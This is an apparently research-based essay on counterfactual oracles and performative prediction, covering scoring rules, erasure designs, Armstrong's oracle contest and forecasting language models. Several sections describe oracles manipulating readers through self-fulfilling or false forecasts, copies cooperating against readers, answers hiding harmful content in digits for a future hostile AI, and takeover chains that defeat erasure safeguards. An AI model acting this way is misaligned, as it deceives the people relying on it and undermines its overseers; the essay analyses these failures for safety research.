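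The belief might not last, either. SilentCal worried that the oracle could correct it by accident, for example by building a helper program that tries things at random and repeats whatever works. Such a program would learn that actions have effects without a theory of itself. Another reader of Rubi and Johannes disliked any design that impairs an AI's thinking, and preferred strange goals to strange beliefs. Strange goals seem better for a very capable system, since learning more about the world could correct a false belief but wouldn't by itself change a goal.

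### Forecasting the world as it will be

All these designs give Alice a forecast of something that won't quite happen. The alternative is to predict the real world, including people's reactions to the forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) traces the idea back to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could make them false. In 1954 Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist, but they didn't show how to find such forecasts efficiently.

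Machine learning researchers now call this subject performative prediction, after a framework that Perdomo and three colleagues introduced in 2020. Let D(θ) be the distribution of outcomes z after someone publishes the forecast θ, and let ℓ(z, θ) be the penalty for error. The framework separates two goals:

- A forecast θ* is stable if θ = θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z, θ) when the outcomes come from D(θ*).
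- A forecast is optimal if it minimises the average of ℓ(z, θ) when the outcomes come from D(θ).

A forecast is stable if no other forecast would score better with the outcomes held fixed, and optimal if it scores best when the outcomes change with the forecast. In the earlier example, the chance that the shares would fall was 30% plus half of the published probability. Under squared error, the stable forecast is 60%, which is accurate, and the optimal forecast is 100%, which manipulates shareholders.

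*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, discusses stability largely as an approximation to optimality, because whoever deploys a model usually wants the smallest error, though it adds that stability is easier to certify. For an oracle, Oesterheld and colleagues recommend stability because it gives honest forecasts without rewarding the oracle for its choice among them. One way to reach stability is to forecast whatever happened last time, as in the example of the company whose forecasts rose towards 10.5.

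This method doesn't favour any fixed point, but it still ends up at one of them. In the bank run example, which had fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, a first forecast of 30% leads down towards 10%, and a first forecast of 70% leads up towards 90%. Whether the bank survives therefore depends on an arbitrary first forecast, even though the forecaster isn't trying to ruin it.

Sometimes there is no fixed point. Suppose an event happens if the published probability is 50% or less, and doesn't happen if it is higher. Any published probability is then wrong, and using each outcome as the next forecast gives 0%, 100%, 0%, 100% and so on. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that randomising solves this, using learning algorithms with "no regret", meaning that their average penalty approaches that of the best single model in hindsight.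 A random choice among the models such an algorithm has produced is stable to within the algorithm's average regret, however people react. Without randomising, a stable model may not exist or may be computationally intractable to find.

Stable forecasts can still be uninformative, though. In the example, a forecaster could alternate between 50% and 51%. The event would happen half the time, so hardly any fixed forecast would have done better on those outcomes. But anyone who knew which figure had been published could have predicted the outcome with certainty.

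Perdomo's 2025 paper proves a similar pair of results about calibration, which requires, for example, that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. Forecasters can always achieve calibration efficiently, no matter how their forecasts affect outcomes. But some perfectly calibrated forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when other forecasts would have steered events towards more predictable results. Perdomo treats this as a weakness of calibration. For an oracle, not steering events is a strength, but a forecast that explains none of the variation isn't much use to Alice.

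### Scores for forecasts that change outcomes

These learning methods avoid steering because they treat the outcomes as fixed at each step. An oracle that can foresee people's reactions, and picks the answer with the best expected score, needs a score that doesn't reward steering. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) tried adding audits. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and publishing a forecast moves that chance halfway towards the forecast. With a squared-error score and an expected audit penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and 70%, the oracle does best by reporting 80%. Larger penalties bring the report closer to 70% but never all the way. Combining audits with a flat payment does produce honest reports, because the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. But the auditor needs some way to recognise the true probability,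 and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

A conditional forecast addresses the influence more directly by giving a separate prediction for each possible response. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever it expects many Covid cases. In their simplified model distancing always works, so no single forecast can be right, but the conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is right whatever the government does. They prove that someone who knows only which variables affect which can be sure a correct conditional forecast exists if and only if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it names.

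But the oracle can now manipulate which response people choose. Suppose one treatment works 50% of the time and another works 25% of the time, and a doctor picks whichever has the better forecast. If the oracle is honest, the doctor picks the first treatment and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If it falsely gives the first treatment a 20% chance, the doctor picks the second, whose results are easier to predict, and its expected error falls to about 0.19. Nobody discovers the lie because the first treatment is never tried. Boeken and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions on how people choose, essentially no ordinary scoring rule guarantees honest conditional forecasts.

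One of their two proposals is for the doctor to reward the oracle for how well the patient does, plus a small accuracy bonus that is never large enough to make a worse treatment worthwhile for the oracle. This requires a numerical measure of what the doctor wants, which is often hard to specify.

The other way is to penalize the oracle only for error it could have avoided. Expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, plus a term for the unpredictability of the event. For the shares, an honest 60% has a gap of zero and an unpredictability term of 0.24. The manipulative 100% has a squared gap of 0.04 and an unpredictability term of 0.16. Its total error is lower only because it makes the event more predictable, so the honest forecast scores better once the unpredictability term is removed. The scorer has to estimate that term from at least two outcomes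 for each response that occurs, so the method doesn't suit one-off events. It also gives every fixed point a perfect score, so a self-fulfilling forecast that the bank will survive scores the same as one that it will fail.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) makes oracles compete, so that a treatment's unpredictability cancels out of their scores. Each oracle's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An oracle gains nothing by steering the doctor to the more predictable treatment, because its rivals' forecasts become easier too. Hudson proves that with at least two oracles, and a doctor who acts on the most favourable forecast for each treatment, every equilibrium leads to the best treatment and an honest forecast for it. In toy experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. The main proofs assume that all the oracles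 know the true probabilities, and that each takes the others' answers as given when it chooses its own.

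## How an answer's influence can return through other predictors

Hiding an answer removes its influence only if nobody gets nearly the same answer elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating an erased question, even to a second oracle.

Let E₁ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and E₂ the erasure of the second's. The first oracle reports E(F|E₁), the expected outcome if nobody reads its answer. Alice wants E(F|E₁, E₂), the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. These differ if the first oracle predicts that she will read the second's answer and act on it.

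The fictional company with a base profit of 6 shows how large the difference can be. It earns 6 if nobody publishes a forecast, and 4.2 + 0.6p if somebody publishes one of p. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this rule with a single oracle. The figures for several oracles, here and below, are calculated from the rule, not taken from their experiment.

Suppose every answer has a 1% chance of erasure, and Alice always tries a second oracle if she loses the first answer. The second oracle is scored only if both answers stay hidden, so it forecasts 6. The first oracle can predict that if its own answer is erased, Alice will probably publish that 6 and the company will earn 7.8, so it forecasts 7.78. Since erasures are rare, Alice usually reads the 7.78 without ever needing the second oracle. The first forecast rises to 8.84 if she is willing to try a third oracle, and to 9.47 with a fourth. More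 replacements would take it towards 10.39, close to the self-confirming forecast of 10.5.

Armstrong kept the rule in his 2019 contest for good questions, which required entrants to justify running several oracles on one problem. In his sample question about Google's share price, the programmers wait a month after an erasure before asking that oracle or any other the same question. The rule still lets Alice ask several questions at once. In the original paper, one erasure can cover a whole batch of answers, and the oracle's reward is the sum of its scores on them. Batching related questions makes sense because no answer in the batch can then reveal another that the erasure was supposed to hide.

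### Two oracles with separate erasures

Even if Alice follows the rule, she can't make her competitors follow it. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts that people will see the other company's forecast even if its own stays hidden. If either forecast isn't a fixed point, the other oracle will take people's reaction to it into account and forecast something different.

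Suppose two firms ask separate oracles about the company with a base profit of 6. When an erasure hides one forecast, the other is normally still public, so each oracle predicts 4.2 + 0.6p, where p is the other's forecast. Each adjusts to the other's latest forecast until both forecast 10.5, which is self-confirming.

The forecasts settle slightly lower if the other oracle's answer is sometimes hidden too. If this has an independent 1% chance of happening, each oracle's forecast is 0.99 × (4.2 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 6, and the two forecasts are equal when p is about 10.39. The table gives the results for other arrangements.

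| When one oracle's answer is hidden, the other's is | Both forecasts settle at |
|---|---|
| always public | 10.5 |
| hidden 1% of the time | 10.39 |
| hidden 10% of the time | 9.52 |
| hidden 50% of the time | 7.29 |
| always hidden, because one draw covers both | 6 |

These figures assume that the profit rule applies to whichever single forecast is public, and that each oracle learns the other's usual forecast and reports its own expectation honestly. They don't depend on how investors react to two public forecasts, because neither oracle is scored in that case. The table shows that frequent erasures are a poor remedy, since the forecasts would still be well above 6 even if both firms erased half of their answers.

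Both oracles meet the standards of the original design. The proof that honesty is an oracle's best strategy still holds, but the honest answer now describes a world that contains many forecasts by others. Rubi and Johannes observe that removing one oracle from a large group hardly changes the group, so hiding only one of many answers achieves very little.

They also say that only fixed points can be equilibria in this situation. That is true if both oracles give the same forecast, but they can give different ones. Suppose an event happens exactly when the published probability is 50% or less, so no forecast is a fixed point. One oracle can forecast 0% and the other 100%. When an erasure hides the 0%, people see the 100%, the event doesn't happen and the 0% is correct. When an erasure hides the 100%, people see the 0%, the event happens and the 100% is correct. Both oracles would have excellent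 records, but anyone who read both would get contradictory forecasts.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. In the discussion under Armstrong's contest, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that designers needed to focus on erasures at all. Ordinary training selects the model that best predicts data already gathered from a world where other models were also making predictions. Christiano accepted that this process converges to a fixed point, but asked why that was bad. He wanted to get useful work from machine learning without introducing powerful optimisation directed against people, and a fixed point that nobody has aimed for isn't optimisation of that kind.

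He has a point about the company. The pair of oracles forecasts 10.39, and if the firms publish that figure the profit comes out at 10.43, so their customers get a better forecast than the lone oracle's 6. The bank run is more worrying, because the first guess decided where repeated forecasts ended up. Two honest oracles could reach 90% in the same way and cause the collapse of a bank that would have survived if they had started lower. The bank's customers would lose their money even though nobody chose that outcome.

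Rubi and Johannes conclude that the only way to avoid these fixed points is to predict a world where oracles can't exist, which nobody knows how to train an oracle to do. The last row of the table suggests an alternative. If every operator used the same random draw, an erasure would hide all the forecasts at once and each oracle would predict the company's base profit again. This would require competing firms to agree on a common source of randomness and to lose their forecasts on the same days. In a market that relied on oracles, a day without forecasts would also be news, and traders might react to that.

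### Messages from a later AI

Influence can also come from a predictor or an AI that doesn't exist yet. In the contest discussion, a participant writing as cousin_it proposed asking an oracle to predict a message. The operators would commit to watching events for a week if the oracle stayed silent, and then writing the most useful note they could to their past selves. The note might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. It could also pass on a note from the week after that, so that information travelled back from more than a week ahead.

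cousin_it warned against building such a relay. If the world with a silent oracle eventually produced a hostile AI, that AI could write the note itself, and an accurate oracle would reproduce the text for people in the present. The oracle would be entirely honest, since it would only be reporting what somebody was going to write. Another participant had the same worry about asking an oracle to predict future research posts, because an AI might have written some of them to manipulate readers. Wei Dai, who had made that suggestion, replied that the oracle could predict posts on a private forum inside a safety team. This would make the source harder to corrupt, though it wouldn't help after a complete takeover.

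When an oracle forecasts a single number, the hostile AI has no text to write, but it could still control the outcome that determines the oracle's score. Suppose an oracle forecasts Friday's wheat price on Monday, and an erasure hides its answer. On Wednesday somebody else's project goes wrong and a hostile AI takes over. The AI can now make Friday's price match whatever the oracle wrote. Suppose it will do this only if the oracle's answer would have led people who read it to build a hostile AI sooner. An oracle that foresees all this gets its best score by giving such an answer, perhaps with the harmful part encoded in the last digits of a long number. Alice will read that answer in the 99% of cases where no erasure occurs.

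The oracle in this story cares only about its current score in the world where its answer stays hidden. The hostile AI needs a stranger motive, because it lives in the world where the erasure happened and gains nothing there by rewarding the oracle. Wei Dai pointed out that it would have to give something up in its own world to take over a world where the draw went the other way. Decision theorists call this kind of choice "counterfactual mugging". In the standard puzzle, someone has lost a coin toss and must decide whether to pay. They know that, had the toss gone the other way, a reliable predictor would have given them a much larger sum if and only if they were the sort of person who pays after losing. Experts disagree about the right choice, and nobody knows what a future AI would do. The sacrifice might be small, however, for an AI that already controlled the wheat market.

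Influence can travel back more than one step if forecast periods overlap. Suppose Monday's answer would bring a hostile AI into existence by Tuesday. An oracle that answered the previous Friday, with a forecast due on Wednesday, would then have a hostile AI within its forecast period and the same reason to give a dangerous answer. That answer would in turn affect oracles that had answered earlier. cousin_it thought that messages could be passed back this way from decades ahead.

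Each step has demanding conditions. The dangerous answer has to produce the AI before the earlier forecast comes due, since an answer that only made a hostile AI more likely in ten years wouldn't improve the earlier oracle's score. The chain also has to begin with an AI that would have arisen even if every oracle had answered honestly, so it can bring a disaster forward but can't create one in a world that was otherwise safe.

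Armstrong called the concern very worthwhile and wrote a separate analysis of it. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, he awarded cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw, half of the money set aside for entries that hadn't won a main prize.

cousin_it's own precaution was to use only short-range oracles, and never to consult one during the forecast period of another. A short period leaves a hostile AI little time to take over and arrange the outcome. Without overlaps, influence can't pass from one oracle to the next. But cousin_it saw two weaknesses. Everyone in the world would have to cooperate, and the precaution protects only the past. Whether today's answers are safe depends on whether people still follow the rule next month, when longer or overlapping forecasts might give them an advantage. cousin_it concluded that nobody should use oracles capable of long answers. Wei Dai found this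 too categorical, because such an oracle might still be the best option available in some circumstances, and cousin_it agreed.

The discussion under Armstrong's contest post also produced a less disruptive rule. Whenever an erasure hides a forecast covering N days, people stop using oracles for N days. No later oracle can then cause a takeover during the period that decides the hidden forecast's score. People can use oracles as often as they like the rest of the time, and insurance could compensate customers for the interruptions. The pause doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises from some other cause within those N days.

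This would be a small sacrifice for one operator. Someone who asked for a week-long forecast every week, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, would have to pause about once every two years. But a thousand such operators with independent draws would have about ten erasures a week. If each erasure stopped everybody, hardly anyone could use an oracle. If it stopped only the operator concerned, the other 999 could still supply the next link in the chain. The rule therefore also needs worldwide coordination and, in practice, the shared draw that would have solved the problem of the two firms.

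Designers could instead try to build the coordination into the oracle's objective, by scoring it only if erasure hides its own answer and every other oracle's until the forecast falls due. They would then have to define "every other oracle" to include systems that strangers built to different designs. If each oracle's erasure were drawn independently, all the answers would also be hidden together so rarely that the oracle would almost never receive a score.

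Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because even one word chosen from a list of harmless words can do harm. cousin_it gave the example of an oracle that recommends one of several plans and is rewarded according to how well things turn out. If a hostile AI is about to appear and one of the plans would stop it, the oracle earns more by recommending a different plan, because the AI can then give it the highest possible reward.

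### Copies that choose alike

A myopic oracle shouldn't sacrifice accuracy on its current question to make another predictor's question easier. But Rubi and Johannes argue that it might do so if it treats its choice as evidence about what its copies choose.

Suppose two copies of an oracle answer different questions, each with a separate 1% chance of erasure. An honest answer earns a score of 0.8 in an ordinary world. Each copy could instead slip something into its answer that would make readers behave more predictably, which would raise the other copy's score by 0.2. Doing so makes its own answer slightly less accurate and costs it 0.05. (The numbers are invented, but the argument works for many others.)

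An oracle that counts only the effects it causes will answer honestly. When its own answer is hidden, its score depends on its accuracy and on what the other copy has published. It can't change what the other copy does, so slipping something into its answer would only lower its score by 0.05. The other copy reasons the same way, and both score 0.8.

An oracle that treats its choice as evidence expects its copy, which runs the same program, to make the same decision. If it is honest, the other copy is probably honest too, and its expected score is 0.8. If it manipulates its readers, the other copy probably does the same, and its expected score is about 0.95, since the other copy's answer will almost certainly be public when its own is hidden. It therefore chooses to manipulate, although it cares only about its own score on the current question. With these numbers, a 63% chance that the other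 copy will make the same choice is enough to favor manipulation.

This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Some decision theorists think cooperation is the rational choice when the players are copies. Here the copies would be cooperating at the expense of the people reading their answers, which makes that conclusion less attractive than it might be for ordinary agents.

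Rubi and Johannes point out that one oracle answering a series of questions is in the same position with respect to its past and future answers as copies on separate machines are with respect to each other's. They think the danger is greatest if the oracle expects more questions before the first is settled. They expect oracles that reason this way to be better at slow, subtle manipulation, while those that count only causal effects are more likely to produce an obvious self-fulfilling prophecy at a critical moment.

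Building an oracle that considers only causal effects would stop it from cooperating with copies built the same way. But it might share the world with an oracle of another kind, because its operator can't control how every other oracle makes decisions. Suppose that other oracle is already certain to publish something that will lead to a hostile AI, and that the AI will reward any oracle that has done the same. Then, if the causal oracle's own answer stays hidden, a dangerous answer will earn it the best score. Purely causal reasoning therefore leads it to the same answer, even though it hasn't made a deal with anyone.

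Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher in the contest discussion, tried to remove the gain from cooperation. He was considering a scheme in which people use an oracle's answers to smaller questions to check its hidden answer to a larger one. He first suggested rewarding the oracle only if erasures had hidden all the smaller answers too. With three smaller questions and a 1% chance of erasure for each answer, all four answers would be erased once in a hundred million attempts. Wei Dai added that people would then have to work through every smaller question without help, which would soon become impossible as the number of questions grew.

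Hubinger next suggested subtracting the average error of the other answers from the error of each one, so that copies that all helped one another would gain nothing overall. But he noticed that the amount subtracted doesn't depend on the answer being scored. The usual method of training adjusts a model according to how its own answer changes the score, so it would produce the same model with or without the subtraction. The subtraction would matter only to an oracle that already cared about the exact score its designers had written down.

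### With only one oracle

A single oracle that answers only one question has no other forecasts to react to, no later oracle to extend a chain, and no copies to cooperate with. But two firms asking about the same company are enough to bring back the self-confirming forecast. This makes it the most ordinary of the problems and probably the first that would appear in practice. It requires neither superhuman intelligence nor an unusual decision theory.

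Even a single oracle with a single question is exposed to a hostile AI that arises independently before the forecast is due. Shorter forecast periods reduce this risk, and a forecast that people can check within minutes leaves very little time for a takeover. Operators could also plan to shut the oracle down and cancel its reward if a takeover seemed imminent. The hostile AI would then have to defeat this safeguard before it could offer the oracle anything.

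An oracle can try to cooperate with copies of itself even if none exist, because it acts on what it believes. If the oracle in the example above were sure that any copy would choose as it did, but unsure whether there were any, it would manipulate its readers once it thought the chance of a copy was slightly more than 25%. Even if its operators knew they had built only one, they would still have to convince the oracle of that.

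## What can be asked, and what explicit answers let users check

Even an operator with only one oracle has to choose questions carefully. After an erasure, a machine compares the hidden answer with what happened, so each question must be about an outcome that somebody will measure even if nobody has read the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. Suppose a hospital tries a new drug only when the oracle's forecast is good. After an erasure the doctors have no forecast, so they don't try the drug, and there is no result to compare with the oracle's answer. A careful answer then earns the oracle no more reward than a careless one. To get useful forecasts, the hospital must commit to testing the drug whenever an erasure hides the answer. If it asks about 500 drugs a year, with a 1% chance of erasure each time, it will have to test about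 five a year without a forecast.

A hospital might accept that for drugs that have already passed safety tests. But an engineer who wants to know whether a reactor design would melt down can't promise to build the reactor to find out. When a real test would be too dangerous, operators can only ask about a substitute, such as the result of a computer simulation, and judge for themselves how well it matches the real test.

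The commitment also has the benefit that it can remove the oracle's reason to lie. In an earlier example, a doctor chose whichever of two treatments had the better forecast, which gave the oracle a reason to lie about the better one. After an erasure, the doctor hasn't seen either forecast. If she tosses a coin to choose the treatment, and the machine scores the forecast for the one she uses, the oracle can't influence her choice and does best by being honest about both. When there is no erasure, she reads both forecasts and picks the better treatment.

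The coin toss also helps her to learn what the treatment causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates how hard this can be with the question of whether the economy will do badly if the Democrats win an election. The right answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them to win and then continues. Similarly, if doctors gave one treatment mainly to their sickest patients, an accurate forecast for those patients would make the treatment look worse than it is. Patients who get a treatment by coin toss are, on average, no sicker than the rest. Nobody can decide an election by coin toss, so this remedy works only for choices that the operators control.

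Armstrong suggested a similar commitment for choosing among a million research projects on AI safety. The operators ask the oracle which project would most consistently beat the others. After an erasure, they fund two random projects for a year and compare them. This works in principle, but they would fund the project the oracle named after only two in a million erasures. With a 1% chance of erasure, the oracle could earn a score about once in 50 million questions. A shortlist of ten projects would raise that to once in 500.

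The outcome must also be known by the end of the episode. One entrant in Armstrong's 2019 contest for good questions wanted to promise the oracle a reward in the distant future if its unread advice would have been extremely useful. That broke the contest's rule about episodes, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the usefulness of advice that nobody followed.

When Wei Dai proposed asking an oracle for the contents of future newspapers, partly as a warning of disasters, he noticed that it couldn't warn of a disaster that would disable its own scoring. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a small war this year and a 5% chance of one large enough to destroy the scoring machine. If the large war happens, the oracle earns nothing whatever it answered, so its best-scoring forecast covers only the other 95% of cases. It will put the chance of war at about 10.5%, although the true figure is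 15%. If Alice asked only about the large war, its best-scoring answer would be zero.

### From a number to a text

The simplest answer is a number. In one contest entry, the oracle predicts how the 100 members of a citizens' assembly, picked at random from the public, would vote on a proposed law, and is penalized for every vote it gets wrong. The entrant based the idea on the Irish assembly of 2016, which discussed abortion. The question is convenient because the assembly meets whether or not an erasure happens, so the operators don't have to arrange a test.

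With Armstrong and O'Rourke's score, a numerical answer is the average outcome the oracle expects, so a company that is certain to earn 6 gets the same forecast as one that is equally likely to earn 5 or 7. But one erasure can cover several questions, so Alice can also ask for the expected square of the profit, which is 36 for the first company and 37 for the second. Subtracting the square of the expected profit gives the variance, a standard measure of uncertainty, which is 0 for the first company and 1 for the second.

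A probability is the same kind of answer, for a quantity that equals 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out, forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both amount to "yes" but express very different confidence. Another contest entry proposed giving the oracle every question due to be settled by a certain date on Metaculus, a forecasting website, and rewarding it with the points it would have earned there.

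Alice can also ask for the most likely of several options together with its probability. Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for this is

R = I_E × S(I_{X=x}, o)

X is whatever the oracle has to identify, such as the next prime minister, x is its guess, and o is the probability it gives that guess. I_{X=x} equals 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. S is the same score as before, except that the curve g must now rise with o. For any guess, the oracle does best by reporting its true probability, and its expected score after an erasure is then g(o). Since g rises, the oracle prefers the guess with the highest probability. If g(o) = o² and three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, honest reports have expected scores of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the first candidate.

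Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a language model with this same score (using g(o) = o²), and it answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of cases. A correct guess made with low confidence scored almost nothing, so the score did little to encourage the model to look for one. When they added a point for every correct answer, the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

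The extra point doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty, because it doesn't depend on the stated probability. The new reward is another case of Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, with g(o) = o² + o. For a guess with a 10% chance of being correct, the expected score rises from 0.01 to 0.11.

Text is the richest kind of answer and the hardest to score. Scoring it requires a measure of the distance between the oracle's text and whatever people later write. Chandak and colleagues left long forecasts out of their work because it is unclear how to grade them. Averaging is also less useful for texts than for numbers, because a text halfway between two likely texts may make no sense.

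### Armstrong's contest

Many contest entries were attempts to get useful texts safely. Wei Dai suggested asking for the best posts that would appear on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, during some future period. After an erasure, the operators wait for the period to end and collect the posts with the most reader votes. A machine learning model then measures how similar the oracle's hidden posts are to the real ones. When there is no erasure, researchers can read the predicted posts immediately and start from ideas they would otherwise have reached later.

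Wei Dai thought this fairly safe because the posts would resemble what researchers would have written themselves. He also saw that the oracle's text might exploit flaws in the similarity model, in which case the operators might need a simpler measure. A more ordinary weakness is that an accurate oracle will reproduce a mistaken argument if forum readers would have admired it, because the oracle earns its score by predicting what they will like.

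Wei Dai's most ambitious entry, "Superintelligent Agents", asked the oracle to predict what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and the operators would then do it. The committee could recommend further questions, such as what would happen if it took a certain action, and commit to taking that action and recording the results if the answer was erased. After asking about several actions, it could ask what it would recommend if it knew all the predicted results. The entry's name is accurate, because if a machine carries out each recommendation automatically, people no longer make the decisions. Keeping those decisions with people was the main reason for wanting an oracle.

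cousin_it's proposal of a note from one's future self, described earlier, is close to this. Wei Dai observed that the note could simply recommend an action, and that the main difference was that a real person would then decide whether to take it. His own version would be faster.

Hubinger's scheme with smaller questions aimed at problems too hard for a person to solve alone. After an erasure, the oracle's penalty is

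L = d(H(Q|M), M(Q))

M(Q) is the oracle's hidden answer to the question Q, H(Q|M) is a person's answer with the oracle's help on the smaller questions, and d is the distance between the two texts. An oracle that learned to predict the person's assisted answers could answer harder questions by itself, and could then give better help with questions that were harder still.

One participant found a flaw that doesn't depend on planning for the future. Suppose the oracle answers every question with the same text, a convincing argument that the reader should give that text as their own answer. A person who consults the oracle on a smaller question is persuaded and copies the text. The copy matches the hidden answer, so the penalty is zero. The text is a self-confirming prediction, and erasure doesn't prevent it because the person reads some of the oracle's answers while producing the outcome. Wei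 Dai asked why the operators shouldn't just predict what some people would write after thinking for a while without an oracle's help.

Another entry shows how easily a question can go wrong. The operators would commission a book to build public support for life-extension research and ask the oracle to predict its contents. The entrant suggested basing the reward on the published book's sales or its effect on public opinion. But after an erasure, the public reads only the book that people wrote. The reward would be the same whatever the oracle had answered, so the oracle would have no incentive to answer well. Basing the reward on how closely the oracle's version matched the published book would fix this.

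In June 2020, Armstrong announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* that Wei Dai had won the $350 prize for the counterfactual oracle. He explained that the best suggestions sped up difficult human work by having the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done it themselves, and he thought Wei Dai's were the most useful of these. Hubinger received $50 for the scheme with smaller questions, and Christiano received $50 for criticising it. Wei Dai also shared the other $350 prize, for low-bandwidth questions, with William_S. Wei Dai proposed asking where to look for evidence of serious crimes, and William_S proposed having the oracle choose the most useful line of criticism of a plan.

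Armstrong's choice makes sense given the basic limit on questions. People were going to write the forum posts anyway, so an erasure makes little extra work for the operators and always produces something to compare with the oracle's answer. (Imitating people is also one proposed route to readable reasoning.) However, the oracle supplies only what people would have produced by the end of the forecast period. Asking for work from further in the future would yield more, but it would also leave more time for the chains of influence that cousin_it found.

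### What a reader can check

An explicit answer has a definite meaning only if the question has one. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, also from Astral Codex Ten, describes asking a commercial AI forecaster whether a new project would end the common cold. To make the question precise, the author asked for the chance that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%. One of its reasons was that the United States doesn't routinely measure how many people catch colds. If that is right, it may be impossible to score the answer even in 2040, although its meaning is clear.

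Once someone measures the outcome, a reader can score the forecast. Probabilities are usually scored with the Brier score, which is the squared error. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. A single score is weak evidence. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that forecasts can be calibrated only in aggregate. Readers therefore need a calibration record, which groups similar forecasts and compares the probabilities in each group with how often the events occurred. If events given a 70% chance happen 60% of the time, the gap for that group is 0.1. The calibration error is the average gap across groups.

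A counterfactual oracle's track record should include only erased answers, because the answers people read are forecasts of a world where nobody read them. With a 1% chance of erasure, Alice would need to ask about 10,000 questions to which the oracle answers 70% in order to collect 100 scores. Even then, chance alone could easily move the share of those events that happened by five percentage points. She would also have to relax the protocol enough to learn the scores of erased answers after their episodes had ended. This would give an oracle that cared only about the current episode no reason to behave differently.

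Explicit answers also let users estimate how much the oracle influences the world. Armstrong suggested in 2019 that operators could compare a prediction that assumes an erasure with one that doesn't. A large difference would be a warning that the forecast can drive the outcome. For the company with a base profit of 6, the first prediction is 6 and the second is the self-confirming forecast of 10.5, a difference of 4.5.

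This comparison overstates the influence of the forecast Alice would actually publish, since publishing 6 adds only 1.8 to the profit. It also requires the oracle to take its own readers into account when making the second prediction, which the design was supposed to avoid.

Because forecasts are erased at random, users can also measure the effect of publishing them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, the 26 companies have base profits from 0 to 25, with an average of 12.5. If Alice published accurate forecasts of those base profits, the average profit would rise to 16.25. Over many episodes, she could discover this difference of 3.75 by comparing published cases with erased ones, without a second forecast and without knowing the formula. She would learn only the average effect on profits, not the effect on any particular company or on anything that nobody had thought to measure.

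### Language models that forecast

In 2025 and 2026, several groups trained language models to forecast by rewarding them for accuracy on questions that were already settled. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used 5,120 such questions. For each one, the model received news published before a cutoff date and produced four forecasts. A separate model determined the outcome from later news, without access to the forecasts. The reward for each forecast was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is another proper scoring rule. Training then made the higher-scoring forecasts among the four more likely.

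Training improved the model's Brier score on 293 later Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size without this training, which had a Brier score of 0.211.

Training data for this is now easy to produce. Chandak and colleagues used one language model to write questions from about 248,000 news articles and another to check them, which left about 52,000 questions. The main danger was that a question might give away its answer. Over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and training on unfiltered questions made the model worse. A fairly small model trained on the filtered questions did about as well as much larger commercial ones.

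Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, let a model search for its own evidence, with filters to remove anything published after the cutoff. They trained it on 2,113 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a shared probability. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, where lower is better, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 and three other commercial models. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market price scored 0.189. Calibration improved more clearly, with the error falling from 0.185 to 0.128.

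Afifi and colleagues hid the market price from the models. When models could see it, they all moved towards it and none reliably beat it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found the same pattern on ForecastBench, a public benchmark for AI forecasters. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had reliably beaten the market prices it was shown. A good score on such questions may therefore mostly reflect other people's forecasts.

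The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench, uses superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, as its human standard. In its *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101 on a Brier score adjusted for difficulty, where lower is better. By July 2026, according to the Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

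The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human standard stays fixed. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Institute lists the same problem as a caveat and plans a new round with human forecasters.

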